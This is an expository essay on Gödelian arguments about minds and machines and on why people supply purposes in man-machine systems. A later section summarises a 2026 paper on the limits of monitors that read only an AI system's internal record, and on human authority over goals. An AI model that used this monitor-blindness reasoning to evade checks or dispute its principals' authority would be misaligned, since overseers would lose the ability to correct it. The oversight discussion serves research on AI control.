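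Lucas held in his original paper that a fallible machine which corrects itself is still subject to Gödel's theorem. He is right about a machine that marks its corrected statements as final, because another program could list those statements as the axioms of a formal system. But the program just described never marks anything as final, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to the set of assertions it ends up keeping. Mathematicians treat most published theorems as settled but occasionally find mistakes in them years later, so it is unclear which kind of machine models them better.

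In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) suggested that mathematicians who sometimes find an entirely new method are unavoidably liable to error. This is a conjecture, since his only evidence was that the most reliable people seldom find really new methods. If a kernel checks a machine's guesses, it removes the errors but also confines the accepted results to the theorems of one formal system. A machine gains from the freedom to err only where it may also change the system or assert what it has not proved.

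Lucas's supporters can reply that the machine's failure is not an ordinary mistake. In the 1950 paper, Turing imagined asking a machine whether a machine described to it would ever answer "yes" to any question. If the description bears a certain relation to the machine being questioned, that machine will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing thought people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pride in the machine's failure. But a person can usually see a mistake when somebody points it out, whereas the machine's failure follows from its design. Lucas could also repeat his reply to Putnam, that an inconsistent machine would assert any statement.

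*Did Gödel Prove that We Are Not Machines?* (Krajewski 1988) explained that an inconsistent machine need not behave so badly. It may never derive a contradiction, because the proof may be too long to matter. Large programs often run well despite bugs in seldom-used parts, and mathematicians developed the calculus for centuries on inconsistent foundations. A machine might also use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the possible replies to Lucas.

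In a retrospective paper he read to a conference in 1990, Lucas admitted that his argument "can avail us nothing" against someone who says that people are machines with a deeply buried inconsistency. He objected that this form of mechanism undermines itself, because mechanists offer rational arguments for it, and no rational argument can stand if all minds are ultimately inconsistent. This objection goes too far, since the early calculus gave mathematicians good reasons for believing many results despite its faulty foundations. The theorems therefore do not prevent a fallible machine from matching a fallible mathematician, although Turing's argument does not show that one could.

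### Good's argument and Lucas's rejoinder

I. J. Good accepted that, for any consistent program, a person can print a Gödel sentence that the program will never print. But in *Human and Machine Logic*, first published in 1967, Good (2003) called this victory over the machine "a hollow one", because a second computer could carry out Gödel's construction in place of the human operator.

Lucas had already answered that even a machine with a Gödelizing operator has a Gödel sentence of its own. Good replied that one can add this sentence too, and carry on. Numbering the stages then requires transfinite ordinals, which continue after all the whole numbers, starting with ω and ω + 1. Good illustrated them with a series of gods in which each numbered Zeus has a maker, Zeus ω made all the numbered ones, and Zeus ω + 1 made Zeus ω. He thought that any remaining case against mechanism would have to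 rest on this kind of counting rather than on Gödel's theorem, and he believed that a well-written program could count as far as any person.

In a 1965 article, Good supposed that the finite internal storage of a computer or a person would put some of these ordinals out of reach. He later withdrew this view because Claude Shannon had proved that a universal computer with unlimited tape needs only one bit of internal storage.

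Good's main argument posed a dilemma for Lucas, who says that he can improve on any program. If Lucas describes how he makes the improvement, somebody can program a computer to make it. If he does not describe it, he has not made a case. In a later passage that Lucas quotes, Good added that Lucas must prove, not merely believe, that he personally can always make the improvement. Anyone with such a proof could use it to design a machine that always made the improvement too.

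In *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*, a short reply to Good's 1967 paper, Lucas (2003) said that Good had misunderstood the game he was proposing. In a game of one-upmanship, the person can always beat the latest machine and the mechanist can always build another, so the result is a draw. Lucas had proposed a matching game, about whether one named machine is equal to a particular person. If that machine fails, a second machine's success is irrelevant, because nobody had claimed that the second machine was the match. Lucas claimed only that people and machines are "incontrovertibly unequal", not that people are superior.

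This is a good answer to the charge of hollow victory, since a single failure is enough to refute a claim of equality. But Lucas also said that because he can refute any specified machine, he can refute them all, and Good's dilemma is about that general ability. Judson Webb put the difficulty more exactly when he argued that if Lucas has an effective method of finding each machine's weak point, a machine can simulate his use of it, and if his method is not effective, he cannot be sure that it will always work.

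In the 1990 retrospect Lucas accepted that his method is not fully effective. Each refutation follows exact rules, he said, but a person who has "got the hang" of the argument can adapt it to new cases without a rule for doing so. He compared the mechanist to a philosopher who rejects mathematical induction. One can show this philosopher that a property holds of 1, of 2, and of any other number he names, but he refuses to conclude that it holds of every number. Lucas thought it reasonable to draw the general conclusion in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because induction is a definite rule, which a machine can also use.

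Lucas returned to Good's objection in a 1996 talk, *The Gödelian Argument* (2003). No algorithm can name all the ordinals that the contest might require, so from time to time people run out of names and must invent new ones. Lucas was confident that human ingenuity would always be enough to do this, though he reported that his critics thought him over-confident. Douglas Hofstadter had argued that human ingenuity might run out as well. Lucas replied that this assumes what the mechanist has to prove. He added that the mechanist has the harder task, because the mechanist must devise a new machine while the mathematician needs only the next Gödel sentence.

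What people have already done cannot settle the matter. David Boyer observed that everything a person produces in a lifetime is finite, so a program written afterwards could reproduce it. Lucas answered that the question is what a living person could still do. Good showed that machines can also use any method of improvement that people can fully describe. Lucas relied on an ability that nobody can fully describe, and gave good reasons for confidence in it but no proof. Good likewise gave no proof that a program could keep up with every mathematician.

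### Sentences that a person cannot assert

Other critics look for a human limit that resembles a machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence. The best-known example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas could consistently assert it, the sentence would be false, and he would be denying that he can do what he is doing. So he cannot consistently assert it, and the sentence is true. Other people and machines can assert it without difficulty.

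The example sentence is named after C. H. Whiteley, who answered Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962). Whiteley objected to settling the question by what he saw as "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", but he did not defend mechanism. Hofstadter later argued that Lucas could not even believe the sentence, and J. E. Martin and K. H. Engleman defended Lucas against Hofstadter.

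Lucas has a reasonable answer. A Gödel sentence is a statement of arithmetic, and its truth does not depend on who asserts it, whereas Whiteley's sentence refers directly to itself and uses an informal idea of consistent assertion. Lucas noted in 1990 that one can dismiss the liar paradox as viciously circular, and that Gödel avoided this charge by expressing his sentence in arithmetic. One could dismiss Whiteley's sentence as circular too. This reply is less effective against McCullough's brain-probe experiment, where the statement the subject cannot correctly believe is about whether a lamp will light. A reasoner may thus be unable to answer correctly merely because the answer depends on what the reasoner thinks, and we can infer little from this about the reasoner's intelligence. However, a full parallel with machines would require a truth of arithmetic that people cannot establish, and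 neither example provides one.

### Answering every machine

Krajewski brought the argument back to arithmetic, taking up G. Lee Bowie's 1982 remark that anyone who follows Lucas's procedure consistently will end up inconsistent. Suppose we number all the machines, and Lucas has a mechanical procedure for answering each one with its Gödel sentence.

1. Collect the answers that Lucas's procedure gives to all the machines. The procedure is mechanical, so some machine on the list, number k, produces exactly these answers.
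2. Suppose that the answers are consistent with one another. Machine k is then consistent.
3. The answer to machine k is therefore a sentence that machine k cannot prove.
4. But this answer is in the collection, so machine k does produce it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the answers are inconsistent.

Inconsistent machines cause trouble for Lucas's argument. Such a machine proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence. That sentence is true only if the machine does not prove it, so in this case it is false. If Lucas gives it as his answer, he asserts a falsehood.

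He might try to answer only the consistent machines, but no program can pick them out. Given any program, we can build a machine that runs it silently and prints 0 = 1 if it halts. The machine is consistent exactly when the program never halts, so a test for consistency would solve the halting problem. Krajewski showed that no partial test will help either. His proof still works if the procedure ignores some machines, provided it is mechanical, answers every consistent machine, and gives each one a sentence that the machine cannot prove.

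Lucas proposed to get the missing information from the mechanist, in what he compared to a two-stage examination. He would ask whether the proposed machine would assert its own Gödel sentence, and he said that a mechanist who did not know had not done his homework. If the machine would assert the sentence, it is inconsistent and fails the first stage as a model of the mind. If it would not, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent machine would assert everything. Its Gödel sentence is then true, and the machine fails the second stage because it cannot assert that truth.

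The examination is fair to a mechanist who claims to know which machine he is, but mechanism requires only that some machine match each person. Nobody need know which machine that is or whether it is consistent. Krajewski also cites William Reinhardt's analysis of a contest in which the mechanist must present only consistent machines. Lucas would win, but he would be relying on the mechanist's ability to always tell which machines are consistent, and that ability is already more than mechanical. Another machine could use the same information. The system F proves "if Con, then G", so a program that is also given Con by the mechanist can derive G.

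Krajewski's inconsistency result applies only to someone who answers every consistent machine by a mechanical procedure, so it does not establish his joking claim that philosophers who believe in a Gödelian proof of their own superiority are inconsistent. Lucas denied that he followed such a procedure, but he then has to assume an ability that no machine has, which is what his argument was supposed to prove. He could avoid both problems by saying only that each machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent, but a program can also list all of these true statements.

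### A computer's understanding of Gödel's proof

In *Human and Machine Interpretation of Expressions in Formal Systems*, Simon and Eisenstadt (1998) examined the objection that people understand Gödel's proof, whereas a computer merely manipulates its symbols. They implemented a proof of Gödel's theorem on a computer and asked how a person or a computer could examine it, understand it and judge whether it was valid.

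To understand Gödel's proof, a reader has to check the steps and also recognise the text as Gödel's theorem, and as a proof that the language of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's system of logic from the 1910s, contains an undecidable statement. Simon and Eisenstadt argued that a person needs a suitable semantics for this, a way of relating the symbols to what they stand for. They found no difference between the processes that people and machines need, and proposed modelling human understanding as a Turing machine with sensory inputs.

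Not finding a difference supports this model but does not prove it, because another analysis might reveal one. Lucas could also accept much of this account of the proof. He agreed in 1990 that a machine can prove "if Con, then G". Asserting G itself also requires a reason to believe that the system is consistent, which understanding Gödel's proof does not provide.

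## The view that people must supply purposes and informal judgement

People may belong in a man-machine system even if no theorem shows that their minds differ from machines. Somebody has to choose the result each program works towards, notice when the written statement of that result leaves something out, and decide what to do in cases the statement does not cover. Several writers of the 1960s based the human role on these tasks, and a mechanist could accept most of their reasoning.

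### Wiener on purpose and speed

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had popularised cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), entirely rejected the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. Many people in the 1950s took comfort from this idea and inferred that the makers could always step in and change what the machine was doing. Wiener's main evidence against it, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), came from checkers (draughts) programs that reviewed past games and changed the weights of features such as mobility and pieces gained. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat its author, sometimes with tactics that the author had not foreseen.

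Wiener allowed that people may sooner or later understand the elements of any machine's behaviour, but he pointed out that they may do so long after the machine has finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the brakes work. An off switch is also useless to operators who lack the information to know when to use it. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his body.

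Wiener's examples are about badly stated purposes. If engineers program a bottle factory for maximum output, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If they train a machine for war on a war game whose rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must first make sure they have given it the purpose they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

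The argument is strongest where a machine acts quickly and nobody can undo the results. The factory owner could have saved himself by visiting the warehouse. A second machine could monitor a fast machine at its own speed, but somebody would have to choose the second machine's purpose too. Even with better machines, people would therefore still have to choose the purposes, as Wiener argued, though his argument does not imply that they choose well.

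### Licklider's division of labour

Wiener's advice assumes that people can work out what they want before the machine starts. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider doubted that they always can. He observed that the computers of his day only solved problems that somebody had already formulated. The programmer had to foresee every alternative, and if an unforeseen one arose, the computation stopped until somebody extended the program. Many problems are very hard to think through in advance, and Licklider thought that people could not even formulate some of them without a computer's help. He wanted the computer to help while a person was still working out what to ask, by exposing flaws in the reasoning or showing unexpected consequences.

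He called this partnership symbiosis, after the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. It differed from older man-machine systems, in which the machine merely extended the operator's arm or eye, and from systems intended to be fully automatic, in which the operators did whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the record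 suggests why he thought computers could help a great deal without taking over the judgements that the calculations were meant to inform.

In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. They may also look for patterns and judge relevance, but only in a secondary role. People fill the gaps when no routine applies. They also handle very improbable situations, which taken together are often too likely to neglect.

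Improbable situations give designers a reason, unrelated to incompleteness, to keep a system open to outside correction. Pickering (2004), in *The science of the unknowable*, finds a similar concern in the work of Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics. Beer tried to build systems, including an adaptive automatic factory, that could adjust to environments they could not fully control. In Pickering's account, Beer held that the world can always surprise us. That would be true even if arithmetic were complete, since a system that proved every truth about numbers would still not predict a strike or a flood. Gödel's theorem alone therefore does not show that a factory's control system needs a manager.

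Licklider did not regard his division of labour as permanent. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

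### Dreyfus on what programs leave out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), expected digital computers to reach their limits much sooner. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published his report. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus reviewed programs for games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by disappointment. He attributed the disappointments to the programs' lack of three human forms of information processing: fringe consciousness, essence/accident discrimination and ambiguity tolerance.

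Fringe consciousness is a marginal awareness of things one is not attending to. Simon and Allen Newell had recorded a chess player who began by noticing that one of his opponent's pieces was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that cues from the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the piece. He said the player could not have found it by examining possibilities one by one, because players consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Outside games, there is no definite limit to the facts that may matter. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past results, but on a particular day the horse's allergy to goldenrod may decide the race. A program could never finish examining every such fact, and if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered.

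Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to see which features of a problem are important. Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned proofs in logic, and they had themselves sorted the twelve rules it used into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus argued that if programmers did not make this distinction themselves, they would need a second program to make it, then a third to structure the second one's problem, and so on endlessly. People avoid this regress because they judge what is essential by their goals, which come from needs. A need may begin as a vague dissatisfaction that a person can identify only on discovering what relieves it, so goals often become precise only while someone is solving the problem. If Dreyfus was right, people often cannot follow Wiener's advice to make sure of the purpose beforehand, and they have to stay involved while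 the work goes on.

Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to leave meanings partly open. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are also uncertain. Dreyfus thought that a computer, which needs every item to be exact, would have to settle all the meanings before it could settle any one. Defining "danger" in chess is circular in the same way, because the definition has to mention threats that depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the idea only as precise as the next decision requires.

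Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas according to whether they depend on these abilities.

| Area | Character | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Word-by-word translation, trial and error in a maze | Good |
| II. Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody has made explicit | Riddles, translation of natural language, recognition of distorted patterns | None |
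| III. Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and calculation is feasible | Noughts and crosses, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics | Good |
| IV. Complex formal | Rules are exact but exhaustive calculation is not feasible | Chess, go, proofs in undecidable mathematics | Slight |

Dreyfus's boundary depended little on the results of Gödel or Turing. Undecidability appears only in Area IV, where he grouped undecidable mathematics with chess. Chess is finite, so a program with enough time could examine every line of play, whereas no program can decide every question in an undecidable class, however long it runs. Dreyfus accepted that the obstacle in chess was practical. He also accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations that describe its physics, although nobody knew the equations and solving them would take prohibitively long.

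For the near future, he recommended cooperation between people and machines, much as Licklider had. A chess player could choose a promising part of the board and leave the machine to count out the moves. In other problems, people would decide what was relevant and make a plan, and the machine would work out the details. He thought that machines that could handle informal matters by themselves would have to be of an entirely different, non-digital kind.

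### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long and angry memorandum, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He said he was disputing only the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions. One of his charges was that Dreyfus compared real computers with imaginary people, a mistake he named the "superhuman human fallacy". A machine that ignores some facts about a horse when betting will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will any other intelligent person, because nobody considers an infinity of facts before placing a bet. Papert made the same point about logic, where neither computers nor humans can decide the validity of every formula.

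Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could succeed. Dreyfus had written as if a computer could search a long list only by checking entries one at a time, although programmers knew much faster methods. He had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. His contrast between checkers and chess had the same weakness. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess, so there are about 7ⁿ sequences of n moves in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess. This is a large difference of degree, but it does not show that computers can master checkers but not chess.

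Dreyfus relied heavily on how thinking feels to the thinker. Papert replied that people's impressions of their own minds do not show an engineer how a machine must work to get the same result, and reveal little even about the brain. For example, we see a clear blue sky without any sign of the separate receptors in the retina.

Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT, and the program won easily. A newsletter then reprinted the game under Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That was a fair reading of the sentence, but he had used the fact as evidence that the boundary was near. His defeat showed that his way of locating the boundary was unreliable, for the reasons Papert gave in his criticisms, though it proved nothing about translation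 or riddles.

### What a system's own record can settle

A more recent argument for outside judgement does not assume that people have any special talent. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how anyone can know whether an AI system is still pursuing the goal that people authorised. They considered a monitor that reads only the system's internal record, which includes every input, state, output and log available to the system. Suppose two possible runs leave the same record, but the system kept to the authorised goal in only one of them. The monitor must give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one. Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same record.

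Li and colleagues give the example of an entry in a paper's bibliography. If the entry has plausible authors, title, journal and year, somebody who reads only the citing paper cannot tell whether the cited work exists. They cite an audit of biomedical papers, which found that roughly one in 277 papers from early 2026 had a reference to a nonexistent work. They also describe a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software, that has to update a particular service. The agent reaches the service through an alias, a name that stands for the real address. If the alias secretly points to a different service that gives the same responses, the agent's record does not reveal the mistake.

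The reasoning is valid, but applying it requires first showing that two such runs are possible in the system at hand. It does not apply if the record contains everything relevant, as when a kernel checks a proof against fixed rules. The result also rules out only a monitor that is right in every case, so one that is usually right may still be useful.

Li and colleagues introduce their argument with Gödel's theorems and describe AI oversight as facing the same divide, but the resemblance is weak. When a formal system cannot settle a statement, a stronger system may settle it by reasoning alone, but reasoning alone cannot reveal where a hidden alias points. Their proof does not assume that the monitor is a computer program, so a mathematician with all the insight that Lucas claimed would do no better with the same record. The monitor lacks a fact, which a program can often fetch, for example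 by searching a library catalogue or checking the identity of the service.

They do use Turing's work in a separate result about whether a system will keep its goal in the future. For any program, one can build a system that simulates it and changes goals if the program halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every system of this kind, whether it will keep its goal forever would therefore solve the halting problem. Only an oracle could answer all such questions, and they note that treating a person as that oracle "requires a separate argument". Because of this limit, they recommend checking a system while it is running, and they give a rule for how far apart the checks may be.

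### Better judgement and the right to decide

Writers on human oversight often confuse the claim that people judge some matters better than machines with the claim that people are entitled to decide them. A patient is entitled to refuse an operation even when a surgeon, who knows more, rightly recommends it. Comparing people's performance with a machine's can test whether people judge better, but whether they are entitled to decide is a moral, legal and political question.

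Licklider expected people to form hypotheses and recognise what was relevant because they did these things well. He did not make clear whether people should set goals because they were better at it than machines or because they had a right to. His phrase "at least in the early years" suggests the reason was ability, since a right to set goals would not lapse merely because machines had improved. Dreyfus's arguments were almost entirely about ability.

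Progress since then has badly damaged the claim about ability. Learned models are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on many examples, not from rules a programmer wrote for each case. They translate natural languages, interpret ambiguous sentences and recognise distorted images, all Area II activities, for which Dreyfus saw no possible program. Computers also beat the best human players at chess and go, which are Area IV activities. A defender of Dreyfus can say he was right about programs built from explicit rules. He had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a reasonable description of a learned model. But Dreyfus thought such a machine could not be a digital computer, and learned models run on digital computers.

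Learned models also counter Dreyfus's argument about an endless series of planning programs. Training can give a model a working distinction between the relevant and the irrelevant without anyone stating a rule for it, much as he said people learn Area II skills from examples. His point about needs still partly holds. If people discover what they want only while working on a problem, nobody can fully specify what they want for a model at the start. But a model may help them find out by producing drafts and questions, so people no longer formulate problems without the machine's help, which is what Licklider had hoped for. People remain the main source of evidence about whether a result satisfies them.

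The claim about entitlement does not depend on any of this. Li and colleagues use the word "principal" for the person or institution authorised to set a system's goal. A machine that clarifies what the principal already intends supplies information, but changing the goal requires authority. They hold that people or institutions have this authority under rules that institutions have adopted, not because they reason better. One of their examples is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed. The airline would have been just as responsible if the chatbot had known its fare rules better than any employee.

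Li and colleagues conclude that systems serving human purposes cannot do without human judgement. This follows partly from how they set up the question, since they consider only such systems and define the right goal as the one the principal has set. Someone who thinks a wiser machine ought to choose goals for people would reject that starting point, and answering them would require an ethical argument that logic cannot supply. Li and colleagues also leave open whether a given principal's standard is legitimate. For example, a company may have legal authority over its system's goal even though the people the system affects have had no say in it.

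Authority can also become nominal if the people who hold it understand too little. Wiener imagined a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and thought the slave must often have dominated the master he was supposed to obey. Google reports that AI now generates 75 per cent of its new code and that engineers approve it. A better checker could replace the engineers if their role is to find errors, but not if it is to accept responsibility for the company. In that second role, they still need enough evidence, time and power to refuse the code.

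## Whether a reasoner can know that the system it relies on is sound

Both people and formal systems can prove that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To assert the sentence itself, a person must also know that the system is consistent, and most of the dispute over minds and machines is about whether people can know this.

Hilary Putnam argued against Nagel and Newman in 1960 that, given any machine, a person can prove only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this too. If the machine is very complicated, the person probably cannot prove that it is consistent, and then neither of them can prove the Gödel sentence. The argument Lucas published a year later also needs the premise that the person can prove the machine consistent.

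Knowing whether a system is sound can be very hard. The Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture of 1859 about the zeros of a certain function, is equivalent to the statement that a particular program never halts. Koellner considers adding the hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, the program halts and Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, which contradicts the new axiom. If the hypothesis is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. Anyone who knew whether this system was consistent would therefore know whether the Riemann Hypothesis was true.

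Lucas and Penrose could reply that they mean an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, who might settle the hypothesis in principle. But their argument has to work for any system the mechanist names, so this mathematician would have to be able to tell whether any given system is consistent, which no machine can do. As Koellner points out, assuming this ability amounts to assuming the argument's conclusion.

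Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in "God, the Devil, and Gödel" (1967). Suppose that a person is a machine, and that some formal system yields exactly what the person can prove. If the person could prove which system it was, and that it was sound, the person could also prove that it was consistent. But the system does not prove its own consistency, so it would not yield everything the person can prove. The argument leaves open that the person is a machine, but rules out that the person knows both which machine it is and that it is sound. The person could even have a copy of the program, as long as the person could not establish that it was the right one.

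### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had reached much the same point in his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, which was published only after his death. He distinguished objective mathematics, which consists of all true mathematical statements, from subjective mathematics, all the statements that the human mind could ever prove. The incompleteness theorems imply that no sound formal system contains all of objective mathematics. Gödel drew only a conditional conclusion about subjective mathematics. Nobody can consistently claim both to see with certainty that a system's axioms and rules are correct and to believe that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that they are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency does not follow from the axioms.

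The argument does not exclude a finite rule that happens to produce everything people can prove. If such a rule exists, people can never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produces is correct. The human mind would then be equivalent to a machine that cannot fully understand how it works. Gödel suggested that people would mistake this inability for inexhaustibility.

Gödel therefore stated his conclusion as a disjunction, which has a short proof. Either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the mind can conceive would settle them.

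1. Assume that everything the mind can prove is true.
2. Suppose that the theorems of some formal system F are exactly the arithmetical statements the mind can prove.
3. F is then sound, so by the first incompleteness theorem there is a true arithmetical statement that F does not prove.
4. The negation of this statement is false, so F does not prove the negation either.
5. The mind can prove only what F proves, so it can never settle the statement.

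If there are no absolutely unsolvable problems, step 2 must be wrong, and no machine matches the mind. Both halves of the disjunction may also be true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that it can settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove either. He expected a proof of the first once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

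Gödel thought both alternatives opposed materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems that its working cannot be reduced to the brain's, since the brain looks like a finite machine made of neurons. If there are absolutely unsolvable problems, it seems that people did not create mathematics, because creators know all the properties of what they create. Both inferences need much more than logic. The premise about creators, for instance, is open to question because programmers write programs without knowing whether they halt.

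The proof of the disjunction uses only one fact about the mind, that whatever it proves is true. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, observes that Reinhardt's version of the disjunction holds for any set of arithmetical truths. One such set is the arithmetical truths that somebody has written down in Belgium. Either no program lists exactly these truths, or some arithmetical truths are missing from the set, and in this case some are obviously missing. Nobody knows which half of the disjunction is true for the idealised human mind, and the disjunction does not help us find out.

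### What logicians can prove about each half

Koellner examined Lucas's argument in a system called EAT. Reinhardt had shown that the disjunction is a theorem of EAT, so Gödel was right to call it mathematically established, if one accepts the system's principles about truth and the idealised mind. Reinhardt also distinguished three strengths of mechanism. In the formulas below, K is the set of arithmetical statements that the idealised mind can prove, Fₑ is the set that machine number e produces, and K before a statement means that the mind can prove it.

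| Thesis | Formula | Meaning | Status in EAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Some machine matches the mind | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| Strong | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | The mind knows that some machine matches it | Consistent (Carlson) |
| Super strong | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | There is a particular machine that the mind knows to be its match | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

The strong and super strong theses differ only in the order of two symbols, but the difference is like that between knowing that some raffle ticket will win and knowing which one. Mechanists claim only the weak thesis, so Lucas and Penrose need to refute that one.

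Since the weak thesis is consistent with EAT, nobody can prove in EAT that the mind surpasses every machine. A simple reinterpretation shows that nobody can disprove it there either. If we read "the mind can prove that" as "it is true that", all the principles of EAT still hold. Under this reading, no machine matches the mind, because no program lists exactly the truths of arithmetic, and no problem is absolutely unsolvable, because the mind can prove every truth. EAT therefore neither proves nor disproves either half of the disjunction. Koellner found the same for DTK, the richer system he used to examine Penrose's second argument.

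Koellner deliberately chose principles that give the mind more knowledge than any person could have. Most of the valid formulas it is supposed to know have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. An argument that fails under these assumptions would also fail under weaker ones, but because the assumptions are so strong, the results are weak evidence about the abilities of living mathematicians.

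Another of Reinhardt's theorems is closer to the situation of someone who uses a prover. If the mind can prove, statement by statement, that a certain system captures whatever the mind can prove, then the mind cannot prove that the system is consistent. So an ideal mathematician who could show that a prover covered all human methods could not prove that the prover was consistent. The theorem does not apply to a prover that covers only some of these methods, and people can sometimes use the others to prove such a prover consistent.

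### A machine that knows its own program

According to the logician Hao Wang, Gödel said in conversation that if a computer were equivalent to mathematical intuition, people could not know both its exact specification and that it worked correctly. Carlson's result covers a mind that knows its methods are truthful but not which machine it is. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a machine that knows which machine it is but not that its methods are truthful.

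Alexander's machine knows whatever follows from its axioms. For any number n, he wrote down a set of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic, some laws of knowledge, and the claim that the machine's knowledge is exactly what program n lists. From n, one can compute a program that lists everything that follows from these axioms. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's, which in effect lets a program use its own text, guarantees that for some n, this program and program n list the same things. For that n, the claim and the machine's other axioms are all true, so everything the machine knows is true. But it does not know that everything it knows is true, and if it did, Reinhardt's contradiction would return.

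Benacerraf's conclusion therefore needs Gödel's qualification. A reasoner can know which machine it is if it gives up the knowledge that its methods are sound. However, Alexander put the statement about his machine's code among its axioms, so the machine did not discover the code by examining itself. His result shows that such knowledge is consistent, but not that people or machines could acquire it.

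### Charlesworth's theorem about fallible reasoners

All these results assume a mind that never makes a mistake. If we modelled a mathematician as an ordinary formal system, and he once called 91 prime before correcting himself (it is 7 × 13), that one contradiction would commit him to every statement. *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth* (Charlesworth, 2016) collects many doubts about the assumption. Martin Davis, for example, noted that Frege, Church, Quine and other great logicians had proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians widely accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

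Charlesworth wanted a version of Gödel's disjunction that would apply to reasoners like these. He defined an agent as a function that takes some natural numbers and returns natural numbers. Because numbers can encode questions and answers, such a function can represent a person, a computer or a committee. The definition does not require the answers to be consistent or to come from proofs. The agent is given a program's code and asked whether the program halts. It must answer "it halts" or "it does not halt", and only its first answer counts.

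According to the theorem, for every agent, either no software can accurately simulate the agent's inputs and outputs, or there is a particular halting question for which the agent cannot choose the true answer, or both. If some software did simulate the agent, and the agent answered every halting question correctly, the software would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A mechanical method can also take any program that simulates such an agent and produce a particular question that the agent fails to answer correctly.

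The two possible answers have to appear in a single question. If Charlesworth had presented one statement at a time and asked whether it was true, an agent that always said "true" would have accepted every true statement and every false one. A trivial program could simulate this agent, so neither half of the theorem would hold.

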